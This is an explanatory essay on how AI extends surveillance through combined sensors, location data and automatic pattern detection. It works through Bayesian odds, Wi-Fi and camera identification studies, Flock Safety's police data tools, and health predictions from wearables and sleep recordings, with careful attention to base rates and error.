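# How AI Enlarges Surveillance: Combined Sensors, Location Data and Automatic Pattern Detection

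## What surveillance is and the three ways AI extends it

Surveillance means deliberately gathering information about people by scrutinising them. Examples include a detective following a suspect and a supermarket studying what each loyalty card holder buys. English took the word from French in the nineteenth century (*sur*, over, and *veiller*, to watch), and at first it mostly meant a close watch on a suspected spy or criminal. The practice is older, and the sociologist David Lyon notes in *Surveillance* (2022) that the Paris police made better street lighting a priority in 1668 so that they could see more. Over the following centuries, collecting records about people largely replaced watching them in person. Artificial intelligence (AI), software that performs tasks that normally require human intelligence, is a recent surveillance tool.

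In *The Promise and Perils of AI in Medicine*, Robert Sparrow and Joshua Hatherley (2019) identify three ways in which AI makes surveillance easier. AI yields more data and new kinds of data, makes very large databases practical to analyse, and can collect and analyse data continuously without a person directing it. The paper surveys hopes and fears about AI in health care, so its examples are mostly medical, and it gives surveillance little more than a page. The three ways apply equally well to policing or the workplace.

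### Surveillance and loss of privacy

Sparrow and Hatherley define surveillance as "the deliberate gathering of information via the active scrutiny of populations". A neighbour who overhears a quarrel through the wall is not conducting surveillance, because the neighbour did not set out to listen. A clinic that files test results and never studies them is not conducting surveillance either, because it stores the information without scrutinising it.

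Defining surveillance in terms of "populations" suits hospitals and states better than a single tapped telephone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics* starts instead from close and sustained attention to a particular person or group. Lyon defines surveillance as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" for the sake of influence, management, protection or direction. That list of purposes leaves out a voyeur at a window, who has none of these aims but is plainly watching someone. In ordinary usage, surveillance covers both the lone suspect and the crowd in a shopping mall, and AI can extend the scrutiny of either.

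The word "deliberate" is harder to apply when software carries out the surveillance. Lyon points out that a company can assemble a profile of someone from scattered purchases and app data without any operator paying attention to that person. Somebody still chose to build the profiling system, so the gathering is deliberate in a broad sense.

Privacy overlaps with surveillance but is a different notion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a person's right to control how others access or process data about them. By that definition, a hospital that accidentally releases records violates its patients' privacy even though nobody was watching them. Sparrow and Hatherley hold that the possibility of outsiders opening the records can also violate privacy, even if nobody does. Their claim relies on the idea of privacy as control. Philosophers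 who tie privacy to the access that others actually have might reply that little is lost until someone opens the file.

*Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a real leak of this kind. Lee Luda, a chatbot trained on real text conversations, exposed the names, nicknames and home addresses of people whose messages were in its training data. Those people lost privacy without anyone needing to scrutinise them.

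Surveillance can also be objectionable where nobody expects privacy. A nurse who doesn't mind working in full view of colleagues and patients may still object to software that scores every movement the nurse makes. The *Surveillance Ethics* entry gives a similar example from retail. Customers who accept a loyalty card consent to the tracking that comes with it, but shoppers without a card might object strongly if the store matched their credit card payments to itemised receipts, even though they made each purchase in front of a cashier. Sparrow and Hatherley argue that loss of privacy is only part of what is wrong in such cases. In their view, surveillance also changes the relationship between the watcher and the watched, because it puts everyone under suspicion and exposes them to the watcher's power even if the watcher never uses it.

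### Collection, analysis and automatic operation

First, AI expands what surveillance can collect. A sensor is a device that turns something physical, such as light, sound, movement or a heartbeat, into a recorded signal. Software can combine signals from different kinds of sensors, and Sparrow and Hatherley expect the result to be richer and more detailed than earlier data. For instance, a fast pulse could mean that a person is frightened or running, and adding movement data usually makes it possible to tell which.

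Much of the new data that researchers and companies use to study people's health comes from social media, other online activity and mobile phones rather than medical devices. Once they hold the data, it is available for other investigations too, a problem called function creep. Developers also have a constant incentive to gather more, because they need millions of data points to train their models.

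Many of these records are geo-tagged, meaning they include where, and usually when, a device made them. Geo-tags are a type of metadata, which NIST, the US standards agency, defines as "data about data". A photograph's content is what it shows, while its metadata may include when and where someone took it. A few weeks of geo-tags trace a person's activities through time and space.

Sparrow and Hatherley's second point is that AI systems now regularly analyze millions of records in databases with many dimensions and find correlations too subtle for a person to observe directly. A dimension is one recorded attribute, such as age or yesterday's step count. An analyst can plot two or three dimensions on a chart and look for a pattern, but has no comparable way to look at four hundred.

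This kind of work often uses classifiers and embeddings. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as "tumour" and "no tumour". It usually computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold that someone has chosen. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to an image, a text or a signal. Google's *Embeddings* explains that similar items receive lists that lie close together, so the distance between lists measures how alike the items are. A computer can therefore search an entire database for items similar to a given one by calculating distances.

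People use such tools for many different purposes. Lee and colleagues mention a start-up that scanned thousands of Facebook, Twitter and Instagram posts to estimate how likely a prospective babysitter was to abuse drugs or bully others. Even an inaccurate estimate could keep someone from being hired.

Finally, AI can do all this automatically. It can run day and night, often in real time, and flag findings for human attention as required. A classifier applied to a live data stream already does this. Language models, which developers train on large amounts of text to summarise, translate or generate it, have since widened the range of tasks that can be automated. A language model agent uses such a model, along with tools such as web search, to carry out a task of many steps by itself. A classifier only raises an alert, but an agent can also look up the background and write a summary for whoever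 is on duty.

Lee and colleagues examined 321 privacy incidents involving AI from 2012 to 2023 and found surveillance in 150 of them. They judged that AI made the surveillance worse in 134 cases. In 102 of those, it spread data collection to more places through physical sensors and devices, and in the other 32 it increased the amount or variety of data collected. In the remaining 16 cases, AI made no real difference, typically because people had supplied their own data to use a service. They found no case in which AI created a new kind of surveillance risk, though what counts as new depends partly on how risks are classified.

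That last finding covers only the collection of data, because Lee and colleagues limit "surveillance" to that stage. They classify identifying people and drawing inferences from combined data separately, and they did find new risks in those categories. Their count also includes gathering data to train models, some of which would fall outside Sparrow and Hatherley's definition because it involves no scrutiny of the people concerned. The incidents come from a database that relies on press coverage, so the numbers reflect what reporters noticed and are weak evidence of how common each practice is.

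### How the three depend on one another

Sparrow and Hatherley call AI's capacity to enhance surveillance "a feature as much as a bug". Many uses of AI in public health rely on this capacity, as do efforts to detect iatrogenic harm, which is injury caused by medical treatment. They add that doctors and other health workers are likely to be among the first people monitored, because the technology can track their performance. Detecting harm is hard to separate from monitoring staff, because a system that catches a dosing error may well record who made it.

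A large working example is Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a system led by the World Health Organization (WHO) for spotting outbreaks early. It scans news and other public sources for signs of disease, so it monitors the health of populations more than named individuals. More than 110 member states use it, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*. A new version with AI features officially launched on 13 October 2025, according to the EIOS newsletter.

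EIOS also shows why collection, analysis and alerts are of little use without one another. WHO's *Collaboration* page describes a system that processes hundreds of thousands of articles a day from tens of thousands of online sources. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic the volume rose tenfold, and WHO acknowledges that trends and emerging topics are hard to identify quickly at such a scale. WHO plans to improve all three functions. Transcribing radio broadcasts would add data from places with poor internet access. Search by meaning, using embeddings and language models, would improve on keyword matching. An automatic alert would point analysts to unusual events, and a relevance score, based on examples they have labelled, would let them filter out items of no use to them. Without that filter, more radio transcripts would mostly give analysts more to read.

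How much labor automatic detection saves depends on how much footage it picks out. A city with 1,000 cameras running around the clock records 24,000 hours of video a day, and watching all of it once would take 3,000 people on eight-hour shifts. Few cities would pay for that, so most of the footage would go unwatched unless something happened. If a classifier picks out one minute in every thousand, three people can watch the remaining 24 hours of video. If it picks out one minute in ten, the job takes 300 people, and the city is not much better off than before.

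The prospect of analysing data also encourages its collection. South Korea's Ministry of Justice tried to build a system for screening travellers from photographs of more than 100 million foreign nationals who had entered through its airports. Lee and colleagues remark that without the promise of AI analysis, there would be little incentive to collect such data on this scale. They do not test this judgement about motives, but it fits the camera figures well.

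Human attention is still the limiting factor. Sparrow and Hatherley doubt that AI assistants will spare doctors much reading, because manufacturers worried about legal liability will set their systems to flag anything that might matter. Doctors may then have to read everything flagged, which could be more than they read before. Staff who receive too many irrelevant warnings start to ignore them. In one case that Sparrow and Hatherley cite, a patient received a 37-fold overdose of antibiotics despite several computer warnings.

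### Precision, recall and base rate

Whether people can keep up with a system's alerts depends on how many are worth reading. Suppose a hospital uses software to check 1,000 patients' records for medication errors. Eight of the patients have suffered one, and the software issues ten alerts.

| | Error | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| No alert | 2 | 988 | 990 |
| Total | 8 | 992 | 1,000 |

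Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Recall, the share of true cases that the system finds, is 6 out of 8, or 75%. The four mistaken alerts are false positives, and the two missed errors are false negatives. Improving one measure typically worsens the other. If the hospital raises the score needed for an alert, staff will see fewer false alarms, but the software will probably miss more errors.

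Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor guide when true cases are rare, as Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* warns. The hospital's software is right about 994 patients in 1,000, but software that never issued an alert would be right about 992. In a teaching example from Google, a classifier tested on 100 tumours, nine of them malignant, gives the right answer for 91 but detects only one of the nine cancers, a recall of 11%.

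The base rate is how common the thing sought is among everyone examined, and precision depends heavily on it. In the hospital it is 8 in 1,000, or 0.8%. Suppose the hospital runs the same software on 10,000 patients at another site where errors are ten times rarer, so there are again eight to find. With recall unchanged, the software finds six of them. It also wrongly flags about 0.4% of the 9,992 patients without an error, the same rate as before. Staff receive about 40 false alarms along with the six correct alerts, and precision falls from 60% to 13%.

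## Combining sensors to identify and describe people

A police force with licence-plate cameras can get more data in three ways. It can install more cameras and collect more of the same kind of record. It can also collect a new kind of record. The Drive's *Cops Are Already Using License Plate Readers to Stalk People* describes a planned product that would let plate readers also pick up signals from phones, wearable gadgets and car electronics. Finally, the force can infer new facts, such as which cars tend to travel together, from records it already holds.

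More cameras fill the gaps in a car's route, though extra photographs from the same junction usually add little. A new kind of record can answer questions that no number of plate photographs could, such as whose phone was in the car. Inference needs no new equipment, so the people concerned have nothing to notice. It is also the oldest of the three methods. Schneier (2026), in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates*, says the idea is older than AI and recalls that the US National Security Agency used mobile-phone locations to find phones that were regularly near each other.

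Sensor fusion combines signals from different sensors into one estimate of who someone is or what they are doing. How much it helps depends on how strong each signal is and whether the signals contain the same information.

### How much each signal adds

Picking one person out of a crowd is a search with a very low base rate. Suppose a system is looking for one woman among the 10,000 people who pass through a station, and it reports that a passer-by's face matches hers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the match is right. It is simplest in terms of odds:

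posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of signal 1 × likelihood ratio of signal 2 × …

The prior odds are the odds before any signal, here 1 to 9,999. A signal's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the signal is if the passer-by is the woman than if it is someone else. If a face matcher accepts 90% of true pairs (two images of the same person) and 0.18% of false pairs, a reported match has a likelihood ratio of 500.

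With a ratio of 500, about 18 other people in the crowd would also match, so the chance that this passer-by is the right one is only about 5%. The system could then add gait, the way a person walks, with a ratio of 20, and a phone signal with a ratio of 50.

| Evidence so far | Ratio of the new signal | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% |
| Face | 500 | 1 to 20 | 5% |
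| Face and gait | 20 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Face, gait and phone | 50 | 50 to 1 | 98% |

None of the three signals would be worth much alone. The phone signal by itself would leave the probability at half a percent.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent, which here means that strangers who look like the woman are no more likely than other strangers to walk like her. That may well be false. If both models respond partly to age, sex and build, someone who passes one test is more likely to pass the other. If gait mostly repeats what the face already showed, its true ratio after the face match might be 2 rather than 20. The final odds would then drop to 5 to 1, or about 83%, and one identification in six would be wrong instead of one in fifty. A system that still multiplied by 20 would report 98%.

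The result depends just as much on the prior probability, and the example assumes that the woman did pass through the station. If there was only a one in ten chance that she did, the same three independent signals again leave the probability at about 83%.

### How systems combine signals

Engineers can combine signals at several stages. The earliest is the raw signal, before software has recognised anything in it. Liu, Chimitt and colleagues (2025) built FarSight, a research system described in *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, to recognise people at long distances. It combines raw signals by merging successive video frames from one camera into a clearer picture of a face blurred by turbulent air. Raw signals from different sensors are harder to merge because they have to line up in time and space, as when software lays a thermal image over an ordinary one.

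A system can also combine signals at a later stage, after extracting features from each one. Separate models turn the face and the gait into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and a further model processes both together. This model can find connections between face and gait that separate comparisons would miss. However, Liu and colleagues note that embeddings from different models may not be compatible, and that the method can fail when one signal is missing.

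The last stage at which systems can be combined is the final decision. Each system gives its own yes or no, and a rule such as a majority vote determines the result. This works even with products whose inner workings are secret, but it treats a near match the same as a clear mismatch. Many biometric systems therefore combine the similarity scores just before the decision. FarSight, for example, describes a face with 512 numbers, a gait with 8,192 and a body shape with 2,048, compares each list with the records on file, and then combines the three scores.

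Averaging the scores, the obvious method, does not work very well. *A Quality-Guided Mixture of Score-Fusion Experts Framework for Human Recognition* (2025) notes that different models spread their scores differently. If face scores range from 0.1 to 0.9 and gait scores only from 0.7 to 0.8, the face scores will mostly determine the average. The most useful signal also changes from image to image. Face models work well on sharp frontal pictures and poorly at oblique angles, according to *FusionAgent* (2026), while gait models depend less on clothing. FarSight estimates the quality of the input and gives the face less weight when the face image is poor. In one test, this method accepted 81.0% of true pairs, compared with 77.8% for a simpler combination of scores. When there was no usable face, the gain was only half a percentage point.

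Embeddings can also connect different media. Developers train an image model and a text model together on pictures with captions, so that a picture and its caption receive similar embeddings. A computer can then find images that match a typed description, even if nobody labelled them. People can therefore search stored footage for things that nobody had in mind when the camera recorded it.

Police in the United States already search for people by typing a description. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* draws on data showing that they did so at least hundreds of times with cameras from the company Flock Safety. Officers described people's build, clothing or tattoos, and sometimes their race or signs of their political affiliation. Some searches covered many hundreds of cameras at once. Such a search returns whoever fits the description rather than identifying a particular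 person, so searching for an orange vest near a building site narrows the results very little.

### Whether combining signals creates information

Sparrow and Hatherley expect combined data to be richer than what came before. In one sense that is impossible. Let X be a person's identity, Y a signal such as a photograph, and Z anything a computer works out from Y alone. Information theory measures how much one quantity reveals about another as their mutual information, I, and a basic theorem, the data processing inequality, holds that

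I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

If blur has removed every difference between two brothers' faces in a photograph, software that uses only that photograph cannot tell which brother it shows. Software can still produce a sharp face, but the added detail comes from the faces in its training data. Liu and colleagues warn that restoring an image in this way can change the person's apparent identity. They trained their restoration software to aid recognition rather than to produce pleasing pictures, and it modestly raised the share of same-person image pairs accepted as matches, from 62.9% to 64.1%.

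A second signal, by contrast, adds information of its own. Suppose the blurred face could be either brother, and a nearby phone is shared by a couple, one of whom is the younger brother. Neither signal alone identifies the person, but together they point to the younger brother. Combined signals can also describe what people do. If two cameras 2 kilometres apart photograph the same car one minute apart, its average speed between them was 120 kilometres an hour, although neither photograph shows this. Combining signals can therefore reveal facts that no single sensor recorded, provided the signals jointly contain them.

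Processing still matters a great deal in practice, because information in a signal is useless until a model can extract it. An experiment with Wi-Fi is a good example.

### Identifying people from Wi-Fi signals

A human body reflects, absorbs and scatters radio waves, so a Wi-Fi signal changes as someone walks through it. Modern routers aim their transmissions at each device, a technique called beamforming. This requires the devices to report regularly on how the signal is arriving, and they send these reports unencrypted. *BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025) tests whether the reports alone can reveal who is walking past, even if that person isn't carrying a phone.

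The team, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, recorded 197 people recruited from a student panel. Each person walked the same path 40 times at a normal pace and 20 times in each of four other ways: quickly, with a backpack, with a crate of bottles and through a turnstile. The team placed receivers in four positions, one of them in the next room. Because of technical faults, only 161 participants had usable beamforming reports. The team trained a model on 80% of the normal walks and tested it on the rest. It identified the walker correctly 99.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% for random guessing, and it still identified people reliably when they walked in the other ways.

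With such a high figure, the model might have learned something about each recording session instead of the person. To test this, Todt and colleagues gave it recordings of the empty room from just before participants came in. Its two best guesses included the previous or next person recorded only about 2% of the time, so it does seem to have recognised the walkers' bodies.

The accuracy did not carry over from one receiver position to another. When the model was trained on one receiver and tested on the others, it was right less than 5% of the time. Even for the two most similar positions, one above the other, the best result was a little over 25%. Someone who wanted to follow a person between two cafés would probably need earlier recordings of that person from both, labelled in some way.

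There are other reasons for caution about the 99.5%. Participants were 23 years old on average and wore no baggy clothes, skirts, dresses or heels. Todt and colleagues say this may have made the task easier, by leaving the gait unobscured, or harder, by making people look more alike to the system. Each person took part for an hour at most, so the study does not show how well a model recognises someone months later. Most importantly, the model always chose one of the 161 people it had been trained to recognise. The experiment therefore did not measure how often a stranger would pass for the person sought, which the odds formula requires. This may matter little in a building with a fixed staff, but it would be the most important factor in a station, where most people would be strangers to the model.

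More data of the same kind, however, made little difference. The researchers had set up the network traffic to produce as many reports as possible, about ten a second, but discarding many of them hardly reduced accuracy. Trained on only 20% of the walks, about eight per person, the model was still right more than 90% of the time.

The experiment also compared the reports with channel state information, the fuller measurement from which devices calculate them. Todt and colleagues expected the fuller signal to do better, but with the same kind of model it was less accurate, at 82.4%. Reports cannot contain more information than the signal they are calculated from (the data processing inequality), but the two sets of recordings came from separate networks, and the researchers used only part of the fuller signal, 212 numbers at each moment against 740 for the reports. They suggest that compression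 may also have removed noise. An older method with processing designed for the fuller signal beat their simple model on the same data, so the simple model had missed some of the useful information in the signal.

Few devices support the special firmware needed to read channel state information, but ordinary equipment within range can receive beamforming feedback reports without the network's password. The reports are therefore the greater privacy risk, even apart from accuracy. *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025) proposes a form of this feedback that hides traces of human activity with a mathematical guarantee and keeps the connection working well.

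### Recognising people across cameras and at a distance

Cameras are a more familiar way to follow someone from place to place. Software compares footage from cameras whose views do not overlap to find the same person in each. Engineers call this person re-identification, although it usually does not identify anyone by name.

The method in *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) ranks an image of the right person first 96.5% of the time on Market-1501, a standard collection of test images. Results on such collections have improved greatly, but *CMCC-ReID* (2026) warns that the methods generalise poorly to surveillance over long periods. People change clothes, and cameras switch to infrared in the dark. Researchers usually test these two problems separately, but a real system will often encounter both at once.

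In a recent competition under much harder conditions, described in *VReID-XFD* (Hambarde, Proença and colleagues, 2026), ten teams tried to match people between drones and cameras on the ground. The data covered 371 people on seven university campuses in Portugal, Turkey, Angola and India. Each person first walked for 20 seconds in front of a camera at close range, and drones then filmed them in two different outfits, from heights of 5.8 to 120 metres. Given a drone clip, the best system ranked the right person first 37.8% of the time. The average score across teams, which reflects how high the correct matches rank, fell from 33% at low altitude to 18% at very high altitude, where a person may be only a few pixels tall.

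The drop from 96.5% to 37.8% has several causes, including distance, angle and clothing, and the two figures come from different methods. Even so, it would be misleading to quote the easier test as if it described surveillance in general. Even at the lower accuracy, an investigator willing to check ten clips would often find the right person, who was among the best system's top ten candidates 75% of the time.

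The FarSight system shows how combining several biometric signals can improve recognition under difficult conditions. It received funding from BRIAR, a US intelligence research programme. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) describes BRIAR's aim as recognising people from 300 metres or more, through turbulent air or from towers and drones. Liu and colleagues tested FarSight on 424 people, comparing outdoor video taken from long distances or high angles with images and video recorded indoors under good conditions. The table gives the share of same-person pairs that the system accepted at a threshold that also accepted 0.1% of different-person pairs.

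| Signal | Face visible | Face unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 66.4% | 30.7% |
| Gait | 66.3% | 61.2% |
| Body shape | 55.4% | 47.8% |
| All three | 83.1% | 65.0% |

Combining the signals beat the best single signal by almost 17 percentage points when the face was visible, but beat gait alone by less than 4 when it was not. The smaller gain fits the principle that combining signals helps more when they are independent. Without the face, there was little left to combine except gait and body shape, which both depend on the same body.

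Because the threshold fixes false matches at 0.1%, fusion mainly improves recall here. A combined match has a likelihood ratio of 831 (83.1% divided by 0.1%), compared with 664 for the face alone. Among the 10,000 people in the station, a match would be right about 8% of the time instead of 6%. An operator who wanted more reliable matches would have to raise the threshold and give up some of that recall.

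Searching for people who might not be on file was harder still. With the threshold set so that 1% of strangers would wrongly match someone on file, or 100 in every 10,000, FarSight missed 44.9% of the people who were on file. Its face model alone missed 57.1%. FarSight does much better when an investigator already knows that the person is on file. In that case, the right name was among its top 20 candidates 95.5% of the time.

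These tests are closer to real surveillance than the one in a room in Karlsruhe, but the conditions still favoured the system in some respects. It was trained on other recordings made for the same programme, and it compared the outdoor footage with plentiful, good-quality indoor recordings, whereas police looking for a stranger may have only one old photograph.

### What Flock combines

Flock Safety, whose cameras the police used for the description searches, is a US company best known for reading licence plates. According to the trade magazine Security Management, its roadside cameras photograph every passing vehicle and record the plate, make, colour and distinctive features. About 7,000 police agencies are customers. Flock does not disclose how many cameras it has in the US, but a volunteer mapping project estimates more than 100,000, and Harvard's Ash Center estimates roughly 120,000.

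Flock Safety sells two products that combine data. FlockOS shows data from Flock's own sensors in a single display, while Nova adds records from other sources, according to BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates*. Flock Safety's *One Platform One Picture One Clear Mission* lists police records, emergency dispatch, plate readings, jail data and public records, which an officer can search by name, phone number or plate. In Flock Safety's *Why Public Safety Needs a New Kind of Platform* (2025), a detective starts with a partial name and five minutes later has a vehicle, an address and three open cases. This example comes from an advertisement, which does not show how often such links are wrong.

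The contract San Diego's police signed in December 2025 for a one-year trial is better evidence of what Nova offers. It covers plate readings, video, emergency calls, police records and evidence, along with "open source intelligence" and data from other agencies, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The department says it has never used Nova and no longer plans to, so the contract does not show that anyone in San Diego combined these data.

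Flock wanted police to be able to "jump from LPR [licence-plate reader] to person", according to leaked audio reported in 2025 by 404 Media's *License Plate Reader Company Flock Is Building a Massive People Lookup Tool*. The company planned to use people-lookup services, data brokers and data from security breaches. After the report, Flock decided not to use the breached data, according to Wikipedia's article *Flock Safety*.

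Much of what Nova does is joining records rather than sensor fusion in the strict sense, because a plate reading and a jail record do not both measure the same person. The software links them through a shared detail such as a plate number or a name, so the result is only as reliable as that link. A plate leads to the registered owner, who may not have been driving. Agreement between databases can also mislead. If a commercial database copied an address from a public record, the second copy adds no evidence that the address is correct (its likelihood ratio is 1). Copied errors are a practical concern, given that Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), calls the data broker industry "frequently inaccurate".

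Police can also use Flock's software to infer new facts from plate readings, such as which vehicles seem to be travelling together. The ACLU objects that the software now generates suspicion instead of just helping officers find out more about a vehicle they already suspect. A newer Flock tool, OS Investigate, can connect plate readings with case files, arrest records, emergency call logs, ballistics results and commercial identity databases. WIRED reporters reconstructed the tool from files exposed through Flock's login pages, according to The Next Web's *Flock’s new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (2026). Of the ready-made searches the reporters examined, 14 required only a place, a period and a pattern of behaviour, without a plate, name or physical description.

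In August 2026, Flock said the tool was still in development with a small group of police partners and might change before a wider release. It did not dispute the features WIRED described. The files did not show what checks run on Flock's servers, and no published figures show how often the tool's leads are correct. The odds formula gives some reason to doubt them. Two cars that pass the same cameras within a minute of each other on 20 weekday mornings may look closely linked, but the sightings are not independent pieces of evidence if both drivers start work at eight.

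## Health information from devices and medical records

A file can list a person's illness because a doctor diagnosed it or because a model predicted it. Recorded health data are facts that someone entered during a person's care, such as a diagnosis, a test result or a claim (the bill a clinic sends to an insurer). Inferred health data are conditions that a model predicts from other information, such as how a person moves, sleeps, speaks, searches the web or shops. For example, a woman's pregnancy is recorded if her midwife notes it and inferred if a shop estimates from her purchases that she is probably pregnant.

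An outsider who wants someone's health records has to get them from a clinic, an insurer or a government agency, any of which can refuse. But an outsider can infer a condition using only ordinary data that correlate with it, even if the person has told nobody about the condition or does not know of it. The inference can be wrong about a woman merely because she shops or sleeps like people who have the condition, whereas a diagnosis, though it can also be mistaken, usually follows an examination.

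There is no sharp line between recorded and inferred health information. Many smartwatch figures, such as calories burned, are estimates. If an insurer stores a predicted illness in a customer's file, a later reader may mistake it for a diagnosis.

### From a watch's signal to a predicted condition

A smartwatch shines light into the wrist and measures how much comes back. The amount changes with each heartbeat as blood flows through the skin, producing a curve called a photoplethysmogram (PPG). An accelerometer records movement. Software on the watch and phone turns these signals into measures such as heart rate, steps, walking speed and aerobic fitness.

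In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Apple researchers Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 27 of these quantities, using about 15 million weeks of data from 161,855 people who had agreed to take part in a heart study. The software arranges each week's data in a grid with a row for each of the 168 hours and a column for each quantity. Many cells are empty because the watch takes some measurements only at night or during outdoor exercise, and people take it off. The software fills each empty cell with the average for all participants and adds 27 columns marking which values were missing. A neural network then processes the grid forwards and backwards and condenses it into one embedding for the week.

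The network learns to do this without any health information. During training it receives pairs of weeks from the same person, with some of the hours removed. It adjusts its calculations until the embeddings of the two weeks are close together and those of different people are far apart. In effect, it learns to tell one person's weeks from another's, which is close to what software does when it follows a person from camera to camera. Erturk and colleagues, however, used the embeddings to predict health, not to identify anyone.

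The researchers used health information only at the last step. For each condition, they took participants whose status they knew from surveys or medical records and fitted a simple formula to predict it. The formula multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds the results to give a score. The embedding is the same for every condition, so a new prediction needs only a new formula.

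This matters for surveillance because labels, the known answers from which a model learns, are hard to get. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), which introduces a more recent general model called SensorFM, describes health labels as laborious and expensive to collect, and infeasible to obtain after the sensor data has been recorded. With a general model, a company with embeddings for a million customers might need labels from only a few thousand of them to score the rest for a condition nobody had considered when the watches collected the data.

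### How accurate the predictions are

Erturk and colleagues tested their model on 57 tasks: age, sex, 47 illnesses and medications that participants reported when they joined, and eight measures that change from week to week. They mostly measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

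The table compares four ways of predicting a person's condition in a given week. The simple method uses each quantity's average and spread, along with age, sex and body mass index. The pulse model is an earlier model that uses the raw PPG signal.

| Condition | Simple method | Behaviour model | Pulse model | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.737 | 0.765 | 0.829 | 0.828 |
| Pregnancy | 0.804 | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.921 |
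| Respiratory infection | 0.632 | 0.749 | 0.730 | 0.763 |
| Injury | 0.608 | 0.680 | 0.673 | 0.688 |

Combining the models helped most with pregnancy, which changes both the body and daily habits. It did not help with diabetes, because the pulse signal already contained whatever the behavioural data could add. As with faces and gaits, combining sources helps when each provides information the other lacks.

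The pregnancy result does not show how early the model can detect a pregnancy, because the researchers counted every week from nine months before the birth to one month after it. The result also rests on only 385 women who gave birth, compared with 24,225 controls. Similarly, the infection task covers the period from one week before a participant reported an illness to four weeks after, when the participant usually already knew about it.

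For the 47 illnesses and medications, the behaviour model beat the simple method in 39 cases, but the median gain was only 0.017. Much of what watch data show about chronic illness can therefore be estimated from a few averages and the wearer's age, sex and weight. The two models together estimated age to within about two and a half years on average and almost always ranked men and women correctly. Erturk and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 27 quantities depend on the age and sex that users enter, so the age and sex results partly reflect information the users supplied.

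The participants were volunteers who owned an iPhone and an Apple Watch. Their average age was 41; 62% were male and 79% were white. The researchers do not know how well the model would work with other devices, and many of their labels come from participants' own reports.

### Predicting disease from one night's sleep

Other researchers have tried to predict illnesses that doctors have yet to diagnose. In *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026) trained a model called SleepFM on more than 585,000 hours of polysomnograms from about 65,000 people. These overnight recordings of the brain, heart, muscles and breathing contain far more data than a watch collects. According to *A foundation model for sleep-based risk stratification and clinical outcomes*, clinicians often reduce a polysomnogram to the apnea-hypopnea index, a count of how often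 breathing stops or becomes shallow. They may not use the rest of the recording.

Researchers linked recordings from Stanford's sleep clinic to the patients' later medical records. They counted a disease only if the diagnosis first appeared more than seven days after the night in the clinic, to exclude conditions doctors were already identifying. They then tested predictions for 1,041 conditions on 5,019 patients whose data they had not used in training.

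The main measure was the C-Index, the share of pairs of patients whose risks the model ranks in the right order. Like AUROC, it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. SleepFM reached at least 0.75 for 130 conditions, about one in eight of those tested. It scored 0.85 for dementia, 0.84 for death from any cause and 0.80 for heart failure. The results held up fairly well on Stanford patients from 2020 onwards, none of whom were in the training data. For these patients, SleepFM had an AUROC of 0.83 for both death and dementia.

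Age, sex, ethnicity and body mass index alone predicted death with a C-Index of 0.79. Compared with such simple information, SleepFM raised the average AUROC substantially for neurological diseases, from 0.62 to 0.72, but only from 0.73 to 0.76 for cancers. Its AUROC of 0.90 for prostate cancer is therefore weak evidence that sleep reveals cancer. The model also receives each patient's age and sex, and a model that ranked older men as higher risk than everyone else would order many pairs of patients correctly.

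Most of the recordings came from people whom doctors had referred for a sleep study, so the results may not apply to the general population. They also do not show that a watch could do the same.

Even so, the study shows how old data can gain new uses. Stanford's recordings go back to 1999. Someone who went to the clinic that year for snoring could hardly have foreseen that the recording might one day help estimate a patient's risk of dementia.

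### Good rankings and weak knowledge of one person

A model can rank a population well and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. In the Apple study, 0.95% of the men in the test group reported heart failure, and the two models combined ranked men with an AUROC of 0.884. Erturk and colleagues do not give a threshold, but if the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, that AUROC corresponds to finding about 80% of the men with heart failure while wrongly flagging about 20% of the others. Among 10,000 men, the models would correctly flag about 76 of the 95 with heart failure and wrongly flag about 1,980 others.

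| | Heart failure | No heart failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 76 | 1,981 | 2,057 |
| Not flagged | 19 | 7,924 | 7,943 |
| Total | 95 | 9,905 | 10,000 |

Precision is less than 4%, so about 96% of flagged men don't have heart failure, although a flagged man is about four times as likely to have it as the average man. That may be good enough for a doctor choosing whom to examine, since an examination will clear most of the healthy men. An insurer that raised the price for everyone flagged would wrongly charge 1,981 people more to reach the 76 who have heart failure.

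An organisation that wants only a few likely cases can get higher precision by using a stricter threshold. On the same assumptions, a threshold that found just 20% of the men with heart failure would flag about 76 men, and 19 of them would have it, a precision of 25%. An advertiser might be satisfied with that. The danger of a prediction therefore depends partly on whether its user cares about the people it misses.

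A ranking also doesn't show how large the risks are. If a model doubled every patient's estimated risk of dementia, the order and the C-Index would stay the same, but the estimates would be wrong.

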